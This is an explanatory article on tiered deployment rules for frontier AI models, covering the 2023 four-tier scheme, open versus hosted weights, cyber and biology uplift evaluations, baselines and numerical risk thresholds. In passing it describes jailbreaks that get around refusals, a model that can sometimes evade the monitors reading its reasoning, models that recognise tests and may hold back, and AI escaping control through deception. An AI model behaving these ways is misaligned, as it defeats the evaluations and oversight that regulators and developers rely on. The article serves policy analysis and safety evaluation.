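# Tiered deployment rules for frontier AI models with dangerous capabilities

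## The four deployment tiers and the decision they pose

A tiered deployment rule bases how a developer may release an artificial intelligence (AI) model on the risk it poses to the public. A low-risk model can be released to anyone. A more dangerous one needs safeguards or can go only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked, and a model that no safeguard makes safe enough stays with its developer. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) proposed a four-tier scheme of this kind. The scheme takes up about a page of a long white paper and leaves most of the judgements that determine a model's tier to the regulator.

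People who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the paper, and such rules would bind those companies. In a summary also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager call suspicion about this healthy.

### Frontier models and dangerous capabilities

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models of its time, so the standard rises as models improve. Developers train a general-purpose model on a very broad range of text, computer code and other material, and it can do many tasks it was not built specifically for, such as writing software, summarising contracts and answering questions about biology.

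Anderljung and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Some of them preferred to define the frontier by new and broad abilities alone, because a definition based on danger requires the regulator to judge how dangerous a model is before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Both definitions exclude narrow systems. The paper's example is a drug-discovery program that produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for poisons. Anderljung and colleagues would leave such tools to targeted laws, partly because someone who deliberately builds a tool for finding poisons is much easier to hold liable.

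A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could cause or substantially assist severe harm to public safety. The paper offers four examples:

- enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to each reader, with hardly any instruction
- carrying out cyberattacks on a catastrophic scale
- escaping human control through deception

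A model can have such an ability without ever using it. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still have the knowledge, and a user who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals, can extract it. The same ability is often useful too. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can help the bank's engineers as well as a thief. The paper also judges danger relative to what people can already find. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little, so its knowledge of them should not count as dangerous.

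### Hosted models and open weights

Deployment means making a model available to the public, to selected customers or within the developer's company. When a model is released to outside users, the technical form of the release matters a great deal.

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls. Users send it requests through a chatbot or through a programming interface that lets other software use the model. Because every request goes to those computers, the developer can filter and log requests, suspend accounts, and change the model or shut it down after release.

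With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that make up the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, train it further until it stops refusing requests, and pass it on. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied. Within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. The next month a group at Stanford used outputs from an OpenAI model to turn LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. The group later took the model offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code and instructions for rebuilding it stayed public.

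Hosting slows this spread but does not stop it. Thieves can steal weights, even before release, and as of 2023, rivals commonly reproduced or improved on a result within one to two years of its announcement. The authors thought open release could be an important public good, because it makes advanced AI cheaper and lets academics study large models and hold their makers to account. But they asked for more restraint at the frontier, where one mistaken release could permanently make a dangerous ability available to anyone.

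The whole proposal rests on a difference in cost. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running a finished one cost very little by comparison, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build one. Rules are therefore much easier to enforce on the few developers at release than on the users afterwards.

### The four tiers

In the 2023 scheme, the developer first assesses which dangerous capabilities the model has or could have, and how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. Outside experts test those findings. The assessed risk then determines the deployment rule. The paper presents the scheme as an example mapping, with an imaginary system for each tier.

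| Assessed risk | Deployment rule | Example system |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | No extra restriction under frontier rules; other AI law still applies | A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology and some high-school ones |
| No severe risk discovered, but notable uncertainty | Limits on the transfer of weights to high-risk parties; careful monitoring for new techniques that raise the risk | An assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature as well as a person but produces no new insights |
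| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | State-of-the-art safeguards, such as identity checks on customers, limits on further training, bans on some applications and strict monitoring | An assistant that helps create vaccines but, without significant safeguards, also predicts which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce with enough confidence | No deployment; protection of the weights against theft; possible deletion of the model | An assistant that designs new pathogens able to cause a pandemic like COVID and orders their manufacture on its own |

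For a model to qualify for the first tier, severe harm must be "incredibly unlikely" even if users substantially enhance the model after release. Users do this by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on specialised material), connecting it to search engines and other tools, and finding better ways to prompt it. Testing the model without these enhancements is therefore not enough. The "notable uncertainty" tier is for models whose later enhancement nobody can foresee. A model can move from this tier to the first if monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, finds no clear evidence of severe risk.

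The tier for models with both severe risks and safe uses covers a wide range of releases, from a public chatbot with a filter on virology questions to a model that a dozen screened laboratories may use under supervision. Most of the practical argument about dangerous models is about releases between these two.

The scheme also implies that only a model with no assessed severe risk can be released with open weights. Identity checks, limits on fine-tuning and monitoring of use all require the developer to control access to the model, and it loses that control once it publishes the weights. The developer cannot enforce even the milder limit on transfers to high-risk parties once anyone can download the weights.

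The two most dangerous tiers differ in what safeguards can achieve. This is easy to miss because the examples mostly describe the systems' abilities, with little about their protections. The pathogen-designing assistant belongs in the "do not deploy" tier on the assumption that nobody knows how to make it safe. Better safeguards could in principle move it to restricted release, and a new jailbreak could move the vaccine assistant to "do not deploy". A tier therefore applies to a model together with its safeguards and the evidence that they work. Two equally capable models should be in different tiers if only one developer can show that its safeguards are adequate.

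The paper pays less attention to use inside the developer's own company. For a model too dangerous to deploy, it recommends caution in any further experiments, close consultation with independent safety experts and possibly a regulator's approval. That leaves a company a lot of room to use such a model on its own projects.

### Rules based on computing power or field of use

Lawmakers can also sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Anderljung and colleagues discuss a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which they thought might be more than any model had used up to then. A developer knows the figure before training starts, the figure is hard to dispute, and a company that can pay for that much computing can presumably also pay for compliance.

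Compute is only a rough measure of a model's ability. Training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, and dangerous models begin to appear below the limit. The paper suggests that a formula could lower the limit over time as new models do better on standard tests. That would still leave a loophole, because a developer could publish the weights of a model just under the limit and someone else could train it past the limit.

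Even a perfectly drawn compute threshold would only identify which models a regulator should examine. It could not determine how a model should be released, because two models trained with the same compute can differ in what information about pathogens they contain and how well their filters work. The 2023 paper uses compute as a first step in identifying models that need assessment, and bases the terms of release on that assessment.

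Rules can also vary by field of use, with special duties for AI in areas such as policing or the control of critical infrastructure. Such rules work on organisations that a regulator can identify and inspect. They do much less to stop a person who wants to make a pathogen, who holds no licence and files no reports. That person can use the same general-purpose product as everyone else, so the tiered proposal places duties on the developer before release. It would also keep the sector rules, which address harms that the tiers do not cover.

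### The middle tiers in use

When the paper came out, the restricted tiers were largely hypothetical. Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities this severe. Developers now report such capabilities in products they have released. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help with weapons that called for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, and it released the model under them. In its *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, Anthropic judges that its new model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic released that model in two forms with identical weights. Claude Fable 5.1 is for everyone and has safeguards that block risky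 work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted people and organisations and has some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic kept the same split for the models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On September 3 OpenAI broadly released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. In October Google gave cyber defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Carbon model, according to Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*. Governments have also begun to act on releases. A jailbreak prompted the United States to impose export controls on Anthropic's previous pair of models, which were back on the market by July 1, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security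 Guardrails*.

### What the scheme leaves to the regulator

GPT-6 Astra is a good test case for the 2023 scheme. OpenAI explains that one way for a model to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. That is a severe risk on almost any reading. The scheme permits a restricted release if the safeguards hold with "sufficiently high confidence" and forbids release otherwise. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor and that automated monitoring covers all external use in which it operates tools. It also reports that the model can sometimes evade the monitors that read its written reasoning when testers instruct it to try. It is unclear whether this evidence justifies sufficiently high confidence, because the scheme gives no test for it.

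The word "severe" is nearly as loose. Anderljung and colleagues use it to mean significant physical harm, or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale. They suggest that a regulator could combine the size of the possible harm with its estimated probability, on a scale like that of Britain's National Risk Register, the government's ranking of national emergencies. They concede that such estimates would be "exceedingly difficult and contentious", and they don't say whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten thousand deaths is severe. They mention benefits only in a footnote, where they say the decision to deploy should take them into account. A regulator who follows that footnote will approve models that a regulator who ignores it would refuse.

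The paper calls for state-of-the-art safeguards and a rigorous check that they are reliable. But even the best available filter may still be poor, and stricter filters block more requests from honest users. Anthropic says that it chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity and that its filters will therefore keep blocking some harmless requests. A regulator who demands an even wider margin is also deciding how much legitimate security work to obstruct.

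A model moves from the "notable uncertainty" tier to the stricter one below it when someone discovers a severe risk, which rewards developers who do not look very hard. A company that tests for a week may find nothing and face light rules, while a rival that tests a similar model for three months finds the danger and faces stricter ones. The paper proposes scrutiny by outside experts with enough time, money and access to the model. Developers have since tried applying the stricter treatment when in doubt, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI, too, made a public announcement once it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Stricter treatment under doubt seems the better default for a regulator because it removes the incentive to test less, though it will sometimes restrict a safe model.

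The scheme's weakest part is its treatment of ordinary law enforcement. Societies allow many dangerous tools to be released without restriction because the police catch people who misuse them and the courts punish offenders or award damages. Anderljung and colleagues say in an appendix that they want to regulate only models whose possible harms are too serious for remedies after the fact. But none of the four tiers requires the regulator to check whether such remedies would be enough. Anderljung and colleagues list as an open question whether liability for damages could replace regulation in some contexts. The answer must depend on the harm. A court can order a fraudster to repay the victims, and the prospect of prison deters some people from committing fraud. But punishment can't undo a pandemic, and someone willing to start one may not care about prison.

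### The order of the decision

A regulator who wants to use the tiers has to fill these gaps in order, because most of the answers depend on earlier ones. For instance, the regulator can't judge whether a filter is good enough until someone has decided how much risk may remain.

1. Measure how much danger the model adds to what people can already do without it.
2. Set the level of risk that is acceptable.
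3. Judge whether law enforcement alone keeps the added risk below that level. If it does, the model needs no special rule.
4. If it does not, choose technical safeguards, beginning with the measures that are routine for a hosted model: refusal training, simple filters, usage rules, logging and account suspension.
5. Test whether the safeguards lower the risk far enough.
6. If they fall short, limit the model to vetted users.
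7. If vetted access still leaves too much risk, refuse the release, or withdraw a model that is already out.
8. After any release, keep watching, and change the model's tier when the evidence changes.

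## Measuring how much the model adds to existing danger

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. To estimate it, a regulator has to know what people can achieve with the model and what the same people can achieve with the next best thing:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the number of people who attempt an attack, times the share who succeed, times the average damage per success. A model can raise any of these by encouraging people who would never have tried, helping attempts succeed that would have failed, or letting one attacker target a hundred companies instead of one. Tests mostly measure the share who succeed. The other two factors can matter just as much, but estimates of them are closer to guesswork.

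### Question sets, agent tasks and uplift trials

The easiest test to repeat is a set of questions with known answers. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on questions about fixing failed experiments in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A low score on such a test is fairly good evidence of safety, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be much help with the work. A high score is harder to interpret, because it shows that the model has the knowledge, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Developers used to argue that their models were safe because they scored below experts, but they could no longer say this once the models outscored the experts.

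In an agent task, the model uses software tools to pursue a goal on its own in a simulated environment. Simpler tasks test a single skill, such as exploiting one flaw in one program. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of such tasks at expert level, which no model could solve a year earlier. A real attack involves dozens of such steps, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured it in 3 of 10 attempts. A regulator who had seen only the 73% figure would have overestimated how reliably the model could complete an attack. Agent tasks suit cyberattacks well because the whole attack happens on computers, but they reveal less about weapons that someone has to make by hand.

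In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, give everyone the same tasks, and compare the results. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of marginal risk, but it is slow and expensive. The largest laboratory trial in biology took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million.

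### The UK institute's hardest network

On December 1, 2026, the institute published the results of an agent task much harder than The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the task tested whether a model could find and exploit a way through Zero Energy, a company network that experts had designed to be secure. The testers planted no weak points for the models to find, as they had in earlier networks.

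Three OpenAI models tried it without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Runs in which it captured the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its networks before.

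Several conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public product, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the other conditions. The network had automated defences but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers had intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The test is therefore much better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately in the next version.

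Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for this step because it shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. A regulator needs to know this before judging how good the safeguards must be. The institute thinks its results support rating both models "Critical" under OpenAI's definition. One way for a model to meet that definition is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

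A test on real software and hardware supports the same conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the success rate on the company's hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges, so the test can still measure some further improvement.

The headline results have no human comparison. Some news coverage set the fastest run, which took five hours, against the five months the institute spent on the network. As Thesis9 points out, this compares attacking a network with building one. The test shows a large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, but without knowing how long a skilled human team would need and what it would charge, we can't tell how much the model adds for a criminal group that already employs good hackers. For someone with no skill and a few hundred dollars, the gain is very large.

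### A trial with novices in the laboratory

In biology, the best evidence comes from trials with human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with some of the models' safeguards off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

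Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show whether AI helped. The group with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and when Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people modestly or helped them considerably.

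Most experts had expected more participants to succeed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records before the results were known. According to Hong and colleagues, the respondents forecast that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would complete the core tasks, but both figures were much too high.

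Results are quite different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The two studies used several of the same models, judging by the comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), so better models probably do not explain the gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the results, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

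A later look at the trial's records weakens the case that practical skill is a barrier better models cannot lower. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as completing one planning step, which they could do entirely on a computer. The new analysis found that only 29 went on to the practical stage with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Many of the failures that seemed to come from poor practical skill may have begun with bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes in that advice, so a repeat of the trial today could well find a larger effect.

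### Choosing what to compare the model with

Measuring how much danger a model adds requires a baseline, and evaluators have used different ones. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that compared Anthropic's Fable 5 with an older model, Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster, and those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The company Reflection, which released the weights of its Beam model in November 2026, compared Beam with similar open-weight models. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates a risk as "Limited" if the model does not materially expand the threat compared with those models, and it gives Beam that rating for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

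The choice can move a model from one tier to another. Take the Zero Energy result for GPT-6.2 Astra, and for the moment ignore safeguards:

| Baseline | What GPT-6.2 Astra adds | Tier the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine and ordinary hacking tools | A complete attack for a person who could not have carried one out | Restricted release, or none |
| The previous model, GPT-6 Astra | The same success rate at about 40% of the cost | Whatever tier GPT-6 Astra is in |
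| An open-weight model that fails the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did | Again, a complete attack | Restricted release, or none |
| An open-weight model that passes the test | Perhaps some speed or convenience | Possibly no extra restriction |

The institute has not yet tested other developers' models on the network, so this test cannot show which of the open-weight rows is true. The answer will change once a capable enough open-weight model exists, and a regulator could then move GPT-6.2 Astra to a lighter tier even though the model itself is the same. The same choice arises when a government wants to withdraw a model, as in the dispute over whether Fable 5 added risk.

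A sensible baseline is whatever the likely attacker can obtain. For a novice, that includes search engines and open-weight models. Open-weight models should count at full strength, because a user can train away their refusals. A hosted model should count only for what gets through its safeguards. Comparing two hosted models with safeguards off is useful for measuring progress, but it does not give the marginal risk. If almost nobody can get GPT-6 Astra to attack a network for them, its ability to do so is hardly part of the existing danger. A state with its own hackers has a much higher baseline than a novice, so the same model can add a lot for the novice and almost nothing for the state.

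### A baseline that moves

A regulator who always compares a new model with the latest alternative can let risk rise a long way without ever approving a large increase. Suppose that 2% of attempts at some attack succeed with a search engine alone, and that each new model raises the success rate by one percentage point. A regulator who allows increases of up to one point will approve every model, and after eight releases the rate will be 10%, five times the original. Competition makes this worse, since each developer can cite its rivals' models as the baseline, and its own model then becomes part of the baseline for theirs.

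Defenders of the moving baseline reply that the existing danger has changed. If anyone can download a model that brings the success rate to 10%, blocking the release of another that does the same prevents no attacks and deprives honest users of a useful product. Comparing every model with the world of 2022 would mean blaming new models for harm that would happen without them.

The reply is largely right for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them, but it is much weaker for hosted models. A regulator can require all their providers to tighten safeguards at once, so it does not have to treat what the models currently allow as fixed.

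One answer is to track both the risk that each release adds to what attackers can already get and the running total of added risk since a fixed date. When that total gets too high, the regulator should tighten the rules for every hosted model or pay for better defences, even if the newest model added very little.

An open-weight release near the frontier needs the stricter comparison from the start, because it permanently raises the baseline for every later model. This is somewhat unfair to latecomers, since the developer of the ninth model may face rules that did not apply to the first eight, even if the ninth adds no more danger than each of them did.

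### What makes results unreliable

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and testers often do it badly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were holding the models back. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the people with AI in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image. This is partly realistic, since real novices also use models clumsily. But a determined attacker has longer to practise, and only one attacker needs to be good at it. Thesis9 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded where it failed on Zero Energy if it had been given more time or better prompts. The institute describes its results as a lower bound.

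A result applies to a model tested on a certain date with certain software, so tools that users add after release can also make it outdated.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Simulated networks are tidier than real ones and lack everyday staff activity such as email, and models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. A model that recognises a test could hold back, which would make it look less capable than it is, or behave more carefully than it would with real users. Failures and refusals are therefore more open to doubt than successes. A model cannot fake breaking into a network, so the Astra results hold whether or not the models knew they were being tested.

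Testers can check whether a model is withholding an ability by running the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and comparing the scores. They can read the model's reasoning, though this check is weaker if the model can evade such monitoring. They can also train the model further on the task, which may bring out a withheld ability. If the score jumps after a small amount of training, the earlier score was too low. None of these checks is conclusive, and a regulator should give less weight to a reassuring result when the developer has not tried them.

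Even a perfect test does not measure real harm. The laboratory trial was easier than reality in some ways, because the novices did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or join their separate tasks into one continuous process. It was also harder in some ways, because participants worked alone for four hours a day and could not ask anyone for help. METR concedes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside them. There is a similar problem with the Zero Energy test, which had no security staff. An attack that worked there might fail within minutes on a monitored network, or might be over before anyone looked.

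### Acting on an inconclusive result

A trial that finds no effect is weak evidence that none exists if the trial was unlikely to detect one. In Hong and colleagues' trial, far fewer people finished the core tasks than planned. As a result, they calculate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Earlier trials were mostly smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists one with 15 teams, one with 30 experts and a laboratory study of eight people. None found a significant effect, but the laboratory study was too small for that result to mean much.

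A regulator should therefore look at the top of the plausible range. On the core tasks, the plausible success rate with AI ranged from about a quarter of the ordinary rate to 2.62 times it. At the top of that range, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 17%. If the regulator would accept that much extra success, the model needs no further restriction on this account. If not, the trial has failed to show that the model is safe enough for free release, even though the difference was not statistically significant.

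In the meantime the model needs a provisional tier. For a hosted model, this should normally be release with safeguards, since the developer can tighten them if a later trial finds more danger. When that is possible, METR accepts a few months of somewhat higher risk if misuse is unlikely and the stakes are tolerable, but it makes no such allowance for irreversible releases. So an inconclusive result on a severe danger should be enough reason to withhold open weights, even if the same model could be released behind a filter. If the worst plausible outcome is a pandemic, a few months may be too long even for a hosted model, and the regulator should limit it to vetted users until there is better evidence.

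OpenAI's early warning about GPT-6 Astra supports this default, because later evidence confirmed the warning. If the company had waited for proof, it would have had very little time to build the safeguards. METR likewise argues that biology filters take months to develop, so developers should have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

Provisional restrictions can become permanent because nobody has a reason to revisit them. The regulator should set a date for the next test and say beforehand which results would lead it to loosen the rules and which would lead it to tighten them. METR proposes large trials about every six months, each covering several models, with quicker tests for individual releases in between. Developers could share the cost. A developer that refuses to give testers enough time or access should stay in the stricter tier.

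## Setting the level of risk that is acceptable

Once a regulator has estimated how much danger a model adds, someone has to decide how much is acceptable. One way is to set a risk threshold, a level of expected harm (likelihood and severity combined) above which deployment is unacceptable. For example, a rule might forbid any model that raises the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by more than one in 10,000. The other way is to require further safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen.

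A model can cross a capability threshold and still pose little risk if its safeguards hold or very few people want to use it for harm. But while testers can usually tell whether a model has a capability, nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe.

### Using one threshold to set the other

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. The regulator or company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI capability to actual harm. It uses this to find the level of capability at which the risk would pass the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and decisions about particular AI models depend mainly on it.

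As a hypothetical example, suppose the limit is the one in 10,000 above and two groups of novices seriously attempt such an attack each year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most one in 20,000. If safeguards prevent 99 out of every 100 such groups from getting the model's help, the permitted increase for a group that does get help is 100 times larger, or half a percentage point. That is still far too small for an uplift trial to detect, since the largest laboratory trial so far would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds. The capability threshold therefore has to be something testers can observe, such as whether novices with the model can complete a step that normally stops them.

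Koessler and colleagues also consider applying risk thresholds directly, by comparing each model's estimated risk with the limit. This has several advantages. Because the limit applies to harm itself, a regulator does not restrict an alarming capability that hurts nobody. Regulators can measure risks from cyberattacks and pathogens in the same unit, whereas separate capability thresholds may accidentally allow far more deaths from one than from the other. Setting the limit before estimating the risk prevents a company from seeing a bad result and then deciding that the risk was acceptable. The developer can also find the cheapest way to get below the limit.

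The main objection to a strict limit is that risk estimates are unreliable, and the limit gives companies a reason to make them less accurate. A developer that can't release a model with an estimated risk of two in 10,000 will look for assumptions that bring the estimate down to one in 10,000. To check a company's estimate, the regulator may have to produce its own, but neither side has all the information. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

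The regulator also has to decide which consequences of a general-purpose model count toward the risk limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the limit could include harm by criminals who use the model and exclude, for example, harm to workers it displaces.

They conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions without settling them, at least until the estimates improve. If a model's estimated risk is over the limit, the company might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests. A company could also leave a capability threshold unchanged despite a worrying estimate if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or the capability was very beneficial. This is sensible given how unreliable the estimates are, but it gives a company that wants to release a model two excuses. A regulator should at least require the company to write down which one it is relying on.

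### Limits in nuclear power, aviation and transport

Other dangerous industries have used numerical limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues collect these examples:

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, United States | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| Nuclear power, United Kingdom | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
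| Transport of dangerous substances, United Kingdom | An accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | An accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The British nuclear limit protects individuals. Many regulators use one in a million per year as the acceptable risk of death for any one person. But a limit on individual risk does little to limit disasters, because an accident can be very unlikely to kill any particular person and still kill a thousand people at once. Regulators therefore often add a limit on societal risk, which is stricter for accidents that would kill more people.

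The simplest rule is to keep the average number of deaths per year the same for accidents of every size. A regulator who tolerates an accident with one death every 100 years would then tolerate one with 1,000 deaths every 100,000 years, because both average 0.01 deaths a year. A regulator who thinks a single disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths would set a stricter limit for large accidents. Even under the simplest rule, a regulator would tolerate a pandemic with a million deaths only once every 100 million years. Nobody could show that a model capable of helping to start such a pandemic meets that standard.

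The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. Part of the gap is probably because the limits cover different things, since a country has many tunnels and each can have only a small share of the total risk. For American rocket launches, for example, the regulator used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast) and later replaced these with a single limit of about 100 in a million for all three together.

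An AI regulator would need to limit the total risk from all models before setting a limit for each one, because ten models that each add the maximum permitted risk would expose the public to ten times that risk. Measuring risk over twelve months would suit the business calendar but could be too short, since someone might take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help. A limit that covers only deaths in the regulator's own country would miss most of the harm from a product that people use all over the world.

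British practice requires risks that fall between unacceptable and broadly acceptable to be kept "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Operators must keep reducing such a risk until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The rule developed from a 1974 British law on health and safety at work, and nuclear, aerospace and maritime regulators have since adopted it. Critics say it is vague, encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation.

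ALARP would be useful for AI because a developer that only has to meet a fixed limit has no reason to reduce risk further. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring the company introduced for its most capable models during research adds roughly 20% to the computing being monitored. With only a fixed limit, a company could drop such monitoring as soon as its estimated risk fell below the limit, whereas ALARP would require it to show that the cost of the monitoring was out of all proportion to the risk removed.

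### The lines drawn for AI

American state law has a number for the size of the harm and none for its probability. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the incident must also be one of three kinds:

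- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user

The definition may not cover a billion-dollar hack in which a criminal closely supervises the model, because a human is overseeing it. It may also not cover a fraud that takes $2,000 from each of a million people, because no single incident is large enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, leaves out the words "single incident". That draft would probably cover the fraud's total losses if the other conditions were met.

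SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This is the kind of fixed baseline that stops risk from creeping upwards, because a developer can't excuse dangerous information from its model by saying that a rival's chatbot already provides it.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter in one respect. The version in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed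 amendments in March 2026 that take effect on January 1, 2027. According to the text from the New York State Senate, they rewrite the original article in full, adopting California's definition and replacing the prohibition with duties to publish and report.

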